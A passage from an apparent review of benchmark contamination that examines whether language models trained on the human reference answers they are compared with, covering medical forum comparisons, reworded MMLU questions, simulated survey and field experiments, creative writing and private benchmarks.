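An answer may have become public before the journal published it. The journal's cases come from clinicopathological conferences. *“Thinking” AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data*, a news article about the o1-preview study, describes this teaching format, in which a doctor hears the details of a real case and reasons aloud towards a diagnosis. Other people therefore know the answer before the journal prints it, and some of them may have put it in lecture slides, a conference abstract or a separate report. A model could have trained on one of these even if its training cutoff came before the article.

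The same applies whenever an answer circulates informally first. A programmer may post a bug fix for discussion months before anyone merges it into the project, and economists often share draft papers on field experiments long before a journal accepts them. The relevant date is when the answer first appeared anywhere, which is much harder to establish than the date the benchmark's source published it.

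Cutoffs are imprecise. The date a developer announces often refers to pretraining, as it did in the o1-preview comparison, and the developer may use newer text in later stages. Exposure also declines gradually toward the cutoff, because a case published five years earlier has had time to spread to blogs and revision notes, while one published the month before may exist on a single page behind a paywall. Researchers can get a clearer contrast by using much older questions, but these are more likely to differ from the new ones in topic and difficulty.

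Early circulation and late training data both make a model more likely to have seen the supposedly new questions, which usually shrinks the gap between its scores on old and new questions. They are therefore a good reason to doubt that a small gap rules out contamination, but they can't explain a large one.

### Reworded questions

Rewording a public question avoids differences in topic and date, because the model needs the same knowledge to answer both versions. If it scores lower on the reworded version, it may have been relying on the familiar wording. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, from March 2026, tested this on a sample of 100 MMLU questions from six subjects. GPT-4o paraphrased each question and also wrote a version that referred to key people or things indirectly, the way "the author of *Hamlet*" refers to Shakespeare. The table shows how often six models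 answered correctly.

| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 5.1 points on the paraphrases and 7.0 points on the indirect versions. The study attributes this to reliance on familiar wording, but the new versions may simply be harder. An indirect reference adds a step, since the model has to work out who wrote *Hamlet* before answering the question. GPT-4o may also have introduced mistakes or ambiguities, and the study doesn't report any human check that the new versions were equally difficult or had the same answers.

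The largest drops were in law and ethics, at 19.8 points each. The study links them to a web search that found many MMLU questions online. However, the two subjects it tested here, Professional Law and Moral Scenarios, are not on its list of the 15 most contaminated subjects, and the study relies instead on related subjects such as accounting and philosophy. With about 17 questions per subject, a 19.8-point drop is roughly three questions per model. Rewording can also easily spoil a legal question, because the answer can depend on a single term.

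Some of the figures are hard to trust. DeepSeek-R1 scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, although it is a strong reasoning model. The study explains this as an unusual form of memorisation, but a fault in how the test recorded the model's answers seems more likely. The study's averages by subject also conflict with its averages by model, although both should cover the same answers. Averaged by subject, accuracy on the original questions is 66.0% and the drop on the indirect versions is 11.5 points.

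Such a drop is easier to interpret with a control, such as the clean model in the Llama 2 comparison or the newer coding tasks that Chen and colleagues disguised. If scores fell only because the new wording was harder, the control scores should fall about as much.

A model that has memorised the answers can still pass a rewording test. The models in *LeakScale* did, but Schaeffer and colleagues' small models failed once the wording changed.

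### When a small gap hides a large effect

New questions can also fail to reveal exposure if training on the old ones improves the model's performance on both. Training Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, for example, raised its accuracy on both halves by more than 20 points. The final scores on the two halves differed by only 0.6 points, so a researcher who compared only those scores might have concluded that exposure hardly mattered. Part of the gain may be a real skill, but a researcher can't tell from the gap how far that skill extends, because the new questions have the same format as the old ones.

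Near-copies can hide the effect of a leak in a similar way. GSM1k's writers worked from GSM8K examples, and developers generate large amounts of synthetic data by altering existing problems. If a model's training data includes thousands of altered GSM8K problems, some may therefore closely resemble many GSM1k problems, even if GSM1k itself never leaked. The model's scores on GSM8K and GSM1k would then be similar, and both could be higher than its score on school mathematics problems written in a different style.

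## Comparisons with human answers taken from public websites

In many studies of medical chatbots, raters judge whether a chatbot's answers are better than human answers taken from a public website. Training on those human answers can lower the chatbot's win rate, because a copied answer can only tie with the original, or raise it, because an improved copy may win more often. We therefore can't tell from a chatbot's lead over human writers whether it trained on their answers, and few of these studies have checked.

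### ChatGPT and the physicians of r/AskDocs

Ayers and colleagues entered each r/AskDocs question into a new ChatGPT session so that earlier questions couldn't influence the reply. Health professionals who read both the physician's reply and ChatGPT's preferred ChatGPT's 78.6% of the time. They rated 78.5% of ChatGPT's replies as good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians' replies, and 45.1% of ChatGPT's as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

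The paper reports no test for training exposure and does not list exposure as a limitation. Exposure to these particular replies is unlikely, though, because ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, at most two months after the exchanges appeared, and developers usually finish collecting pretraining data well before a release. The model may still have trained on older threads in which other people asked about the same complaints.

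The paper's examples, which are summaries, contain little sign that ChatGPT recalled the physicians' answers. When someone asked about a lingering cough, the physician suggested a decongestant and raised the possibility of mild asthma. ChatGPT recommended fluids, a humidifier and cough medicine, and mentioned pneumonia and bronchitis. When someone else asked about a lump, the physician replied that an emergency department wouldn't do much before Monday, while ChatGPT's reply described going to one as reasonable if the lump was painful.

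### Later medical comparisons

The largest follow-up, *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025), had new raters judge both sets of original replies to 65 of the original questions. Each of the 1,454 online participants read one question and one reply. The researchers told them either that a physician had written the reply or that a chatbot had, and this was sometimes false.

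On a scale from 1 to 5, ChatGPT's replies averaged 3.30 for empathy when participants believed a chatbot had written them and 3.65 when they believed a physician had. The physicians' replies averaged 2.33 and 2.58. These ratings confirm that people without medical training also find these ChatGPT replies more empathetic than the physicians'. They add no evidence about exposure, because ChatGPT wrote all of its replies in December 2022.

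In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) collected new answers from GPT-4 in August 2023 to 100 questions from a public German website where physicians answer patients. Patients rated GPT-4's answers more useful than the physicians', with an average of 4.04 out of 5 against 2.98. Specialists also rated GPT-4's answers more correct, at 4.51 against 3.55.

The correctness ratings are some evidence against simple copying. A model that copied the physicians' answers would also have copied their mistakes, so it should have scored about the same as they did. GPT-4 scored higher, so it must have used other medical knowledge, unless the specialists mistook fuller explanations for more accurate ones.

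*Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* (Burns, Bice and colleagues, 2026) used 100 exchanges from iCliniq, a telehealth website where people pay to question verified physicians and anyone can read the anonymised answers. Two coders classified the emotion in each sentence, but no raters were asked which answer was better. Almost every answer, whether from a physician or a chatbot, was mainly neutral. The chatbots' answers were harder to read and much longer, averaging 477 words for GPT-4o and 889 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, against 194 for the physicians.

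*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' answers with those of licensed social workers at CancerCare, a support organisation that publishes its answers to patients' questions. Three cancer physicians rated the answers to 25 of these questions without knowing who had written them. The social workers' answers averaged 3.20 out of 5, and all three models did better: Llama 3.1 averaged 3.57, Gemini 1.5 Pro 3.91 and GPT-4-Turbo 4.13.

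Zhu and colleagues searched Google for each question only to exclude those that a web search could easily answer, and they ignored results from CancerCare's own website. The search therefore could not show whether the models had trained on the CancerCare page with the human answer.

| Study | Source of the human answers | When the answers appeared | Models tested | Test for exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
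| Ayers and colleagues | Physicians on r/AskDocs | October 2022 | GPT-3.5, December 2022 | None reported |
| Ruben and colleagues | 65 of the same exchanges | October 2022 | None (reused ChatGPT's replies) | None reported |
| Armbruster and colleagues | Physicians on a German website | No dates given | GPT-4, August 2023 | None reported |
| Burns and colleagues | Physicians on iCliniq | No dates given | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, May 2025 | None in the methods |
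| Zhu and colleagues | Social workers on CancerCare's website | No dates given | GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 | None reported |

Without posting dates, readers can't tell how many of the answers in the last three studies were public before the models' training cutoffs. Many probably were, because these websites keep answers online for years.

*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* reports similar results for two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Assessors gave physicians' Reddit replies a higher share of negative ratings than the models' answers on nine of ten criteria, all except the use of references.

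### Forum replies as datasets

A forum reply can also reach a training corpus as part of a dataset. MedRedQA, which Nguyen and colleagues released in 2023, contains 51,000 questions from r/AskDocs, each with a physician's answer. The exchanges date from July 2013 to April 2022, so they can't include the ones that Ayers and colleagues used. However, a developer who trains a model on MedRedQA exposes it to thousands of similar questions paired with their answers, even without crawling Reddit.

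For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) selected 1,103 of these exchanges in which the physician corrected a false assumption instead of answering the question as asked. In an example modelled on the real posts, a woman with diabetes asks how to remove a splinter from her red, injured toe. She needs to see a doctor urgently, so instructions for removing the splinter herself could be dangerous.

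The researchers acknowledge that the models they tested may have trained on the physicians' replies, which could make a good result misleading. But the models often went along with false assumptions, which the physicians had avoided doing. On 100 of the questions, GPT-5 challenged a false assumption 88% of the time, yet 73% of its answers still accommodated one, for instance by explaining how to remove the splinter. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 78% and 60%.

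Sambara and colleagues then gave the models a list of the misconceptions that each physician had corrected. GPT-5 still went along with a false assumption in 60% of its answers, and Claude in 33%. Even with much of the physician's reasoning in the prompt, the models often didn't answer as the physician had, so a chatbot that had memorised a reply would not necessarily use it. Recall might have more influence in ordinary exchanges, though, since the physicians in these unusual ones deliberately left the original question unanswered.

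### Length, tone and effort

There is direct evidence for several other explanations of the chatbots' advantage, including the length of their replies. ChatGPT's replies in the original r/AskDocs study averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at physicians' replies above the median length, the preference for ChatGPT fell from 78.6% to 71.4%, and for the longest quarter it fell to 62.0%. That quarter starts at about 62 words, so many of these replies were probably still much shorter than ChatGPT's, and comparing replies of similar length might reduce the preference further.

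Length can't fully explain the models' higher scores, because Zhu and colleagues prompted the models to write about as much as the social workers, whose answers averaged 237 words. They also rewrote the human answers to look more like a chatbot's, with bullet points and a summary sentence before each paragraph. But they removed links and the names of support organisations, which may have been some of the most useful parts of a social worker's answer. The raters were cancer physicians, who may value medical detail more than the practical and emotional support that social workers specialise in.

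Longer answers can also be rated lower. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), physicians outperformed ChatGPT in advising on medicines, although their median answer was 77 words and ChatGPT's was 186. The three evaluators correctly identified 209 of the 210 chatbot answers they were asked about. Removing phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" is not always enough to hide who wrote an answer, so raters' opinions of chatbots may influence their choices.

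The replies also differed in tone. Ruben and colleagues had 11 assistants code the r/AskDocs replies without telling them that a chatbot had written some. On a scale from 1 to 3 for how rushed a reply seemed, the physicians' replies averaged 2.42 and ChatGPT's 1.11. ChatGPT scored higher for reassurance, acknowledging the patient's feelings and responding to the details of the question.

This is probably because the physicians had little time. They were volunteers replying to strangers, and Ruben and colleagues warn that physicians may write quite differently to their own patients. A physician with a few spare minutes may give only the essential advice, while a chatbot can write 200 polite words in reply to every question.

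Recall has much less support as an explanation. At least three quarters of ChatGPT's replies to the r/AskDocs questions had 168 words or more, while at least three quarters of the physicians' had 62 or fewer. In at least half of the pairs, then, ChatGPT's reply was more than two and a half times as long as the physician's, so it can't have been just a copy. ChatGPT could still have expanded on remembered advice, and none of these studies tested for that. The differences in length, tone and effort are large enough to explain much of the preference without any recall, but they don't rule recall out.

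### How to test for recall

Researchers could start by measuring how much of each human answer reappears in the model's answer. ROUGE would suit this, because the extra text that a chatbot usually writes doesn't lower the score.

Researchers checking for contamination need to know how much a model's answer would overlap with the human answer even if the model had not trained on it. One r/AskDocs user asked whether to see a doctor after hitting their head on a metal bar. The physician and ChatGPT both listed vomiting, loss of consciousness and a severe or worsening headache as danger signs. Most medical leaflets on head injuries list the same signs, so this agreement is no evidence that ChatGPT had trained on the physician's reply.

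A second physician's answer to the same question would provide a baseline. Two physicians replied separately in 13 of the 195 exchanges. Researchers could compare how closely the model's answer and the second physician's answer each match the first physician's, after allowing for length. Thirteen exchanges are too few for a firm result, but busy forums contain many more such threads. The second reply would have to be independent, because a physician who reads the first one may repeat it or avoid doing so. The second reply could also have been in the training corpus, in which case a model might match both.

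A search for shared wording would miss advice that the model memorized and rephrased. To detect this, researchers could list the recommendations in each answer and look for unusual ones that appear in both. If a physician and the model both suggested an inhaler for a cough, that would be better evidence of memorization than if both recommended seeing a doctor, especially if other physicians rarely suggested an inhaler.

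To help estimate how much recall affects the preference rate, researchers could repeat the blind comparison with questions and replies posted after the model's training cutoff. The new replies should come from the same forum. If researchers instead paid physicians to write careful answers, the chatbot's lead might shrink because the human answers were better, even if recall had never affected the result.

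The effects of copying and improving can cancel out, so an unchanged preference would be more convincing if the model's answers also overlapped with the human answers no more on old questions than on new ones.

Using private answers avoids much of the problem. For *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* (2023), Nov, Singh and Mann took ten exchanges between patients and their healthcare providers from electronic health records in January 2023. The providers' replies had not been on a public website, so a crawler could not have collected them. The researchers also asked ChatGPT to roughly match the length of each provider's reply, which reduced the effect of length. A public forum is easier to use because it doesn't raise the same privacy problems, which is one reason Ayers and colleagues chose Reddit.

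### Two human rivals for WebGPT

An earlier OpenAI system allows a useful comparison between old public answers and newly written ones. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web and write answers with references. They tested it on ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For each question, the best version wrote 64 answers, and another model chose the one it predicted people would prefer.

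Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues also hired people to answer questions using the same text-based browser as WebGPT, and kept some of those questions out of WebGPT's training. Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to these newly written ones only 56% of the time.

The model can't have memorised the new answers, so memorisation can't have affected the 56% rate. The rate against Reddit was 13 points higher, but memorisation may not be the reason. The researchers note that many ELI5 questions receive only a few answers, often written with little effort. The paid writers followed detailed instructions that closely matched the raters' criteria, and included references that helped raters check the facts.

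The two comparisons also used different rating procedures. For the Reddit comparison, Nakano and colleagues removed WebGPT's references and hired new raters, giving them only brief instructions. They consider the comparison with the paid writers more meaningful, partly because the answers were similar in style, which made it harder for raters to identify the source.

To compare a web-searching model fairly with Reddit answers, evaluators must also block the original threads and their copies from the search results.

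### Stories written for the experiment

In creative writing, researchers can prevent models from seeing human answers in training by inventing a task that nobody has attempted. For *A Confederacy of Models*, Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams (2023) asked models to write, in the style of John Kennedy Toole, about an epic fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of Toole's comic novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*. They kept the idea off the internet until the models had written their stories, and found no sign that the character was popular in fan fiction.

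Twelve models wrote five stories each, and five creative writing students wrote one each without access to the models' stories. Ten raters, also creative writing students, scored the stories without being told who had written them. GPT-4 averaged 80.2 out of 100, Claude 74.4 and the human writers 70.1. The human writers had the highest originality score, 8.0 out of 10, compared with 7.6 for GPT-4.

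These results can't come from memorising an existing story about this fight, but they provide only weak evidence that GPT-4 wrote better than the students. The difference in total scores was not statistically significant. Comparing all the scores on individual criteria did show a significant difference, but this treats ten scores from one rater for one story as independent. The models could also have trained on the novel and reused Toole's phrases, although the students had studied his style too.

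Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams contrast their design with that of another 2023 study, by Chakrabarty and colleagues, which used stories that the *New Yorker* had already published. The models in that study wrote their own versions of the same plots. Some of the original stories were online and may have been in the training data, which could have helped the models, but raters still rated the models' stories clearly below the human ones.

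Exposure could still have helped the models, but too little to make up for their disadvantages. The human writers were highly successful authors, including Nobel laureates, and had chosen their own plots, while the models had to follow someone else's.

### Measuring how much comes from the web

Another approach is to measure how much of a text already exists on the web. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, call their measure the Creativity Index. They compare a text with a reference corpus of 900 million web documents and calculate its uniqueness for a chosen minimum length, L:

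uniqueness at L = share of the text's words that are not in any matching run of L or more words

Suppose 40 words of a 100-word story belong to runs of at least five words that also appear on the web, and 10 belong to such runs of at least eight words. The story's uniqueness is then 60% at a minimum run length of five words and 90% at a minimum of eight. The Creativity Index adds up the uniqueness at a range of minimum lengths, so a text with many long matches gets a low total.

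The calculation needs an adjustment for human writing that is already online. A famous speech would match its own copies and score zero, however original it was. Lu and colleagues therefore remove every document that copies, quotes or cites a human text before they score that text. They keep those documents in the corpus when they score the models, because a model that repeats a famous speech has not written anything original.

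When the researchers counted only exact matches, professional authors scored 52.2% higher than the models on novels, 31.1% higher on poems and 115.3% higher on speeches. When the researchers also counted close paraphrases, the gap for novels grew to 102.5%. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and original made little difference.

A low score doesn't prove that a model memorised the matching passages, because common phrases can match by chance and a model may favour ordinary wording. Lu and colleagues also began each model's text with a sentence from an existing human work, which might have led the model to recite what came next. If this were the main reason for the low scores, giving ChatGPT more of the original should have lowered its score further, but it didn't.

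The index can also overstate a model's originality if the reference corpus lacks some of the model's training data. Lu and colleagues recognise this problem with GPT-4, which was trained on newer web pages and private material outside their corpus.

The Creativity Index measures reuse of the web as a whole, so it can't show whether a chatbot drew on the particular answer it is compared with. A medical reply made up of standard safety advice would get a low score even if the model had never trained on the physician's answer. Researchers could still use the index's search method to look for exact and paraphrased matches with the physician's reply alone, then compare the result with the overlap between replies that two physicians wrote independently.

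## Comparisons with published survey and experiment results

Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for people in surveys and experiments. They describe an invented person to the model, such as a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio, ask how that person would respond, and repeat this for hundreds of other invented people. This costs much less than recruiting participants. To check whether the responses are realistic, researchers usually rerun a published study with the model and compare the results. The published results are the reference answers, and the model may have trained on them.

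### Three things a model may have seen

A model may have trained on the wording of a study, on its published result, or on the recorded responses of individual participants. The difference matters, for example, for Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment from the early 1960s, in which participants believed they were giving another person increasingly strong electric shocks. Of the 40 participants, 26 (65%) continued to the maximum of 450 volts, five stopped at 300 volts, and nine stopped between 315 and 375 volts. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) had language models play the participants in this and three other classic studies, and the more recent models reproduced Milgram's finding.

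A model trained on the wording of an obedience experiment but not its results, including the experimenter's scripted line "The experiment requires that you continue," could recognise a test of obedience and make its simulated participants obey. But the script doesn't include how many real people obeyed, so the model might just as easily have 95% of its simulated participants continue to the end.

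A model trained on the published result of Milgram's obedience experiment could give the correct percentage of participants who obeyed to the end, since psychology textbooks often repeat it. But it might still simulate the participants inaccurately. If it played each participant separately and always chose the most likely outcome, all 40 would obey. Even if about 65% obeyed, the rest might stop at the wrong points, because textbooks seldom say where Milgram's participants stopped.

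A model trained on the individual responses could reproduce those details too, including those due to chance. If 65% of the whole population would obey, a new sample of 40 people would typically miss that figure by 7 or 8 percentage points. A model that always produced exactly 26 obedient participants and had five stop at 300 volts would match Milgram's data better than a new group of people would, a sign that it was recalling the results rather than simulating people realistically.

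### Predicting unpublished experiments

The clearest way to rule out recall of a result is to use experiments whose results nobody has made public. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) did this as part of a much larger test in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants. In a typical survey experiment, randomly chosen groups read different texts and then answer the same questions, and the treatment effect is the difference between the groups' average answers. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate the participants and compared the treatment effects in the simulated answers with the 476 real ones.

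The correlation between the predicted and real effects was 0.85, where 1 would mean that they rose exactly in line with each other. It was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data.

An expanded version, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026 and covered 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations again remained high for studies that had not been published or publicly posted, even as drafts, by GPT-4's training cutoff.

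Recall of the results therefore can't explain the high correlation for the unpublished studies. It may still have helped GPT-4 predict some of the published ones, and one group of studies may have been easier to predict than the other. GPT-4 had also probably trained on many earlier experiments about similar subjects. Survey researchers reuse standard questions, so GPT-4 may have seen a study's wording even if its results were unpublished.

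Predictions can also correlate highly with the measured effects and still be the wrong size. If three treatments changed opinions by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicted 2, 4 and 6, the correlation would be a perfect 1 even though every prediction was double the actual effect. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. Its correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

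### Why a match with old studies may not carry over

Few researchers have tested models on new scenarios. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Anthis and colleagues of 53 studies that compare language models with human participants. Only one of those studies, the 2024 working paper on survey experiments, compared a model's predictions for new scenarios with people's predictions of the same data. This criterion is narrow because a study could test new scenarios without asking people to make forecasts. But Hullman and colleagues also report that researchers rarely check whether a study's text was in the training data.

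Researchers may show, for example, that a model behaves like people in a published trust game, in which one player decides how much money to entrust to another, and then use the model to study trust in situations for which they have no human data. If the model trained on the published game but not on anything like the new situations, its success in the game is little evidence that it will behave like people in those situations. Ludwig and colleagues address this problem with their no-leakage condition.

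Hullman and colleagues describe a way to estimate a model's accuracy that works even if the model has memorised some of the material. Researchers define every scenario they want to draw conclusions about, then choose some at random to run with people. Suppose they create 500 versions of a cooperation game by varying the number of players and the amounts of money, and run 50 chosen at random. Because the sample is random, the model's average error on those 50 is a fair estimate of its average error across all 500. Manning and Horton did something similar in 2025, using one part of their sample to choose the best prompts and another to measure accuracy. Such an estimate applies only to the defined set of scenarios, so it can't justify a claim about trust or cooperation in general.

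Even if leakage is ruled out, simulated participants are not necessarily a safe replacement for people. A model might slightly overestimate conservatives' donations and underestimate liberals' by the same amount. Its average error could be zero, yet a researcher using its answers could find a political difference that doesn't exist. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced an estimate off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

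### Field experiments before and after the cutoff

Field experiments study behaviour in ordinary life, for instance by sending taxpayers different letters and comparing how much income they report. Chen, Hu and Lu (2024), in *Simulating Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 Turbo the designs of 15 published field experiments. When asked to pick each study's real conclusion from three options, the model was right about 66% of the time. Its accuracy was 47.9% when it played the participants instead.

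Recall might explain part of this difference. A model that has memorised a conclusion can use it directly to pick the right option, but when it plays customers or employees it has to turn the conclusion into many separate decisions. Playing participants may also be harder regardless of recall.

The researchers chose from the most cited papers in marketing and information systems, which other texts are especially likely to discuss. Yet on one of these, a 2011 study of how information about popularity affects choices, GPT-4 Turbo picked a wrong option in all 30 attempts at each of the three conclusions. The model either hadn't memorised the study or didn't use what it had memorised.

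*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) repeated the multiple-choice test on a larger scale, with 1,261 conclusions from 276 papers in leading economics journals. In one example, the model had to choose whether housing vouchers reduce employment, increase it or have no relationship with it. Across the test, GPT-4o chose correctly 78% of the time. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, but a model could raise that to about half by ruling out "no relationship", since published papers usually report an effect.

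GPT-4o, whose training cutoff was October 2023, was most accurate on papers from 2024. The researchers take this as a sign that memorisation is less of a concern. However, if the papers were spread evenly over the study's 25 years, only 11 would be from 2024, with about 50 conclusions between them. Chance alone could move the accuracy for that year by about 11 points in either direction, or more if the model tends to get all of a paper's conclusions right or all of them wrong.

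The publication dates are a bigger problem because GPT-4o's training data may include earlier drafts of many papers from 2024. If so, similar accuracy before and after the cutoff would be little evidence about the effect of exposure. The check in the *Nature* paper is more convincing because it excluded studies that were already public in any form.

The pattern of mistakes is better evidence against simple recall. The model was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. The consistent wrong answers suggest that it made firm predictions about how people behave, which the experiment contradicted. The consistent right answers could come from either recall or good predictions.

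### Questionnaires and word ratings

Psychologists use the same questionnaires for decades, so the questions, scoring rules and typical answers have had time to spread. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (Ong, 2024) describes research that draws conclusions about language models' traits from their answers to standard personality questionnaires. Ong doubts that a model has a personality in the human sense, and points out that models often answer psychological tasks differently after trivial changes to the wording. This may be because they have memorised the answer to the original task.

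Ong raises the same concern about the Linda problem, a classic demonstration of faulty reasoning. After reading a description of Linda, people tend to judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. That cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. GPT-3 makes the same mistake, but its training data may include descriptions of the mistake, so its answer is weak evidence that it reasons as people do.

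In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) took 263 Lithuanian employees' answers to 68 questions about their work and asked 37 models to answer as particular employees would. To test for memorisation, they separately asked the models to recite a question from its number, or showed them one question and asked for the next. No model recited more than 4.7% of the questions nearly word for word, and 22 recited none. How much a model could recite had no clear relationship with how closely its answers resembled the human ones (rank correlation −0.04).

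The audit rules out recitation of the Lithuanian questions as the reason for the better scores. Like most completion tests, however, it checks only for memorized questions, and a model could have learned the answers from a summary that never quoted the questions. The models may also have learned the questions in another language. GLM-5.1 began listing items from the English version of a work performance questionnaire, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė accept that they can't rule out this kind of exposure.

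Other details of the study make recall of the answers unlikely. The data come from a 2020 master's thesis, and the researchers released the individual responses with the audit, so earlier models had little chance to train on them. There is also little in the results that would need recall to explain it. The best model scored 0.81 for similarity to the human data, about the same as a simple statistical model fitted to other employees (0.82) and lower than the real answers of the people it was imitating (0.89).

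Psychologists publish tables of people's average ratings of thousands of words for qualities such as pleasantness and concreteness. A model's ratings may match a table because the model has learned how people use the words, or because it trained on the table. Researchers could compare the model's ratings with two tables made independently from different people's ratings. Each table's averages contain small chance errors, so a model that has memorised one table would reproduce its errors and match it more closely than the other, while a model with general knowledge should match both about equally well. If both tables might be in the training corpus, researchers would need to collect new ratings.

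Newly written questionnaires give some evidence of how well a model can predict answers without recalling them. *AI可测试性格，并预测人类反应* ("AI can test personality and predict human responses"; Feng 冯, 2026), a news report, describes a study in which Rotem Monsa and colleagues had GPT-4 write two personality questionnaires, one based on the DSM-5, the standard manual of psychiatric diagnosis, and the other on an astrology textbook. ChatGPT then predicted the average answers and the correlations between questions before 600 people completed the questionnaires. Its predictions were highly accurate for both.

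Nobody had answered these questionnaires before, so the model can't have memorised the results, but it may well have been trained on similar questions. One new item, for example, was about whether people often suspect others' motives, and psychologists have asked about distrust many times.

### When a model recognises the experiment

A model trained on descriptions of an experiment may recognise it and respond as it expects a participant to. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examines this in 576 studies that use language models to simulate groups of people. The researchers gave each study's instructions to six recent models and asked them what the simulation was for. The models were right in 65.2% of cases.

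Recognition was most common for famous designs. The models identified the purpose about 95% of the time for bargaining studies such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. In an earlier pilot review of 39 papers, older models had an average recognition rate of 50.8%. *The PIMMUR Principles* concludes that the problem gets worse as models become more capable, but the two figures come from different sets of studies, so part of the increase may have another cause.

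A model may correctly guess an experiment's purpose without having seen the experiment in training, because some instructions make the purpose obvious. Researchers could measure how often this happens by including newly invented experiments, which the models can't have seen.

A correct guess doesn't show that recognition changed the model's behaviour, because the model named the purpose only when asked. The concern is still reasonable, since recognition can change how people behave. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a 1959 study by Orne in which the effect appeared only among participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. The paper also reports rerunning five of the simulations under stricter rules, after which the original group behaviour often disappeared or reversed. However, the rules also covered things like the agents' memory and interactions, so the changes can't be attributed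 to recognition alone.

### Recall or general knowledge

Several studies have found that models exaggerate effects and differences between groups. GPT-4 overestimated treatment effects in the survey experiments. Hullman and colleagues describe a test by Cui and colleagues on 156 published studies. Models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. In the Lithuanian audit, the models' combined answers showed significant indirect effects, where one attitude influences an outcome through another, in four of seven cases where the human data showed none. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal.

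We would expect a model that had memorised individual responses or exact results to get the effect sizes roughly right and to show no effect where the original study found none. This pattern instead fits a model that has learned from many texts which factors usually influence which outcomes, and applies this too strongly. It also fits a model that has memorised a published conclusion but not the numbers behind it. For example, a model that has memorised "people obey authority" but not the figure of 65% could easily make every simulated participant obey.

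A model that has learned from published studies how people tend to behave has gained a real ability, and the results for unpublished survey experiments suggest that GPT-4 had this ability to a considerable degree. A score on published studies reflects both this ability and recall of particular results, so it will usually overestimate the model's accuracy on new studies.

General knowledge can also fail to predict survey results. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) asked four models to estimate what share of their compatriots people in 125 countries believe would give money to fight climate change. The true answers came from a survey in 2021 and 2022. A model that had memorised them would have needed only the country's name. But when the models were given only that name, the correlation between their estimates and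 the survey results was close to zero, ranging from −0.12 to 0.10.

The estimates improved only when the prompt included the share of people in that country who were actually willing to give, which raised the correlations to between 0.46 and 0.67. Other facts about the country, such as its income, education and temperature, made almost no difference. Powdthavee and Geiger found little evidence of memorised answers when they asked the models to recall the data directly and compared versions trained before and after its publication.

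The average error made the model look much better. With all the information in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by only 5.1 percentage points. But most of the 125 countries had similar values, so guessing the overall average of 41.3% for every country would have been off by only 5.4 points. A researcher who looked only at the model's error might have suspected memorisation or credited the model with insight into the countries.

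## Preventing exposure and correcting scores

The unpublished survey experiments gave clear results because no model could have trained on their outcomes. Benchmark builders can get similar protection by keeping reference answers private from the start. If answers leak, developers can try to remove them from the training corpus or, after training, estimate the score the model would have got without them.

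### Privately written references

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which describes OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, shows how expensive private references can be. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and mechanical engineering. Each task consists of a request, often with supporting files, and the finished work of the expert who wrote it. Other experts compare this work with a model's without knowing which is which, so the reference serves as a human comparator.

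A crawler cannot collect a reference answer that has never been online. However, GDPval's experts based their tasks on real work, such as legal briefs, and some of that work may already have been public. OpenAI also published the requests and supporting files for 220 tasks, so later models may be trained on the questions without the reference answers.

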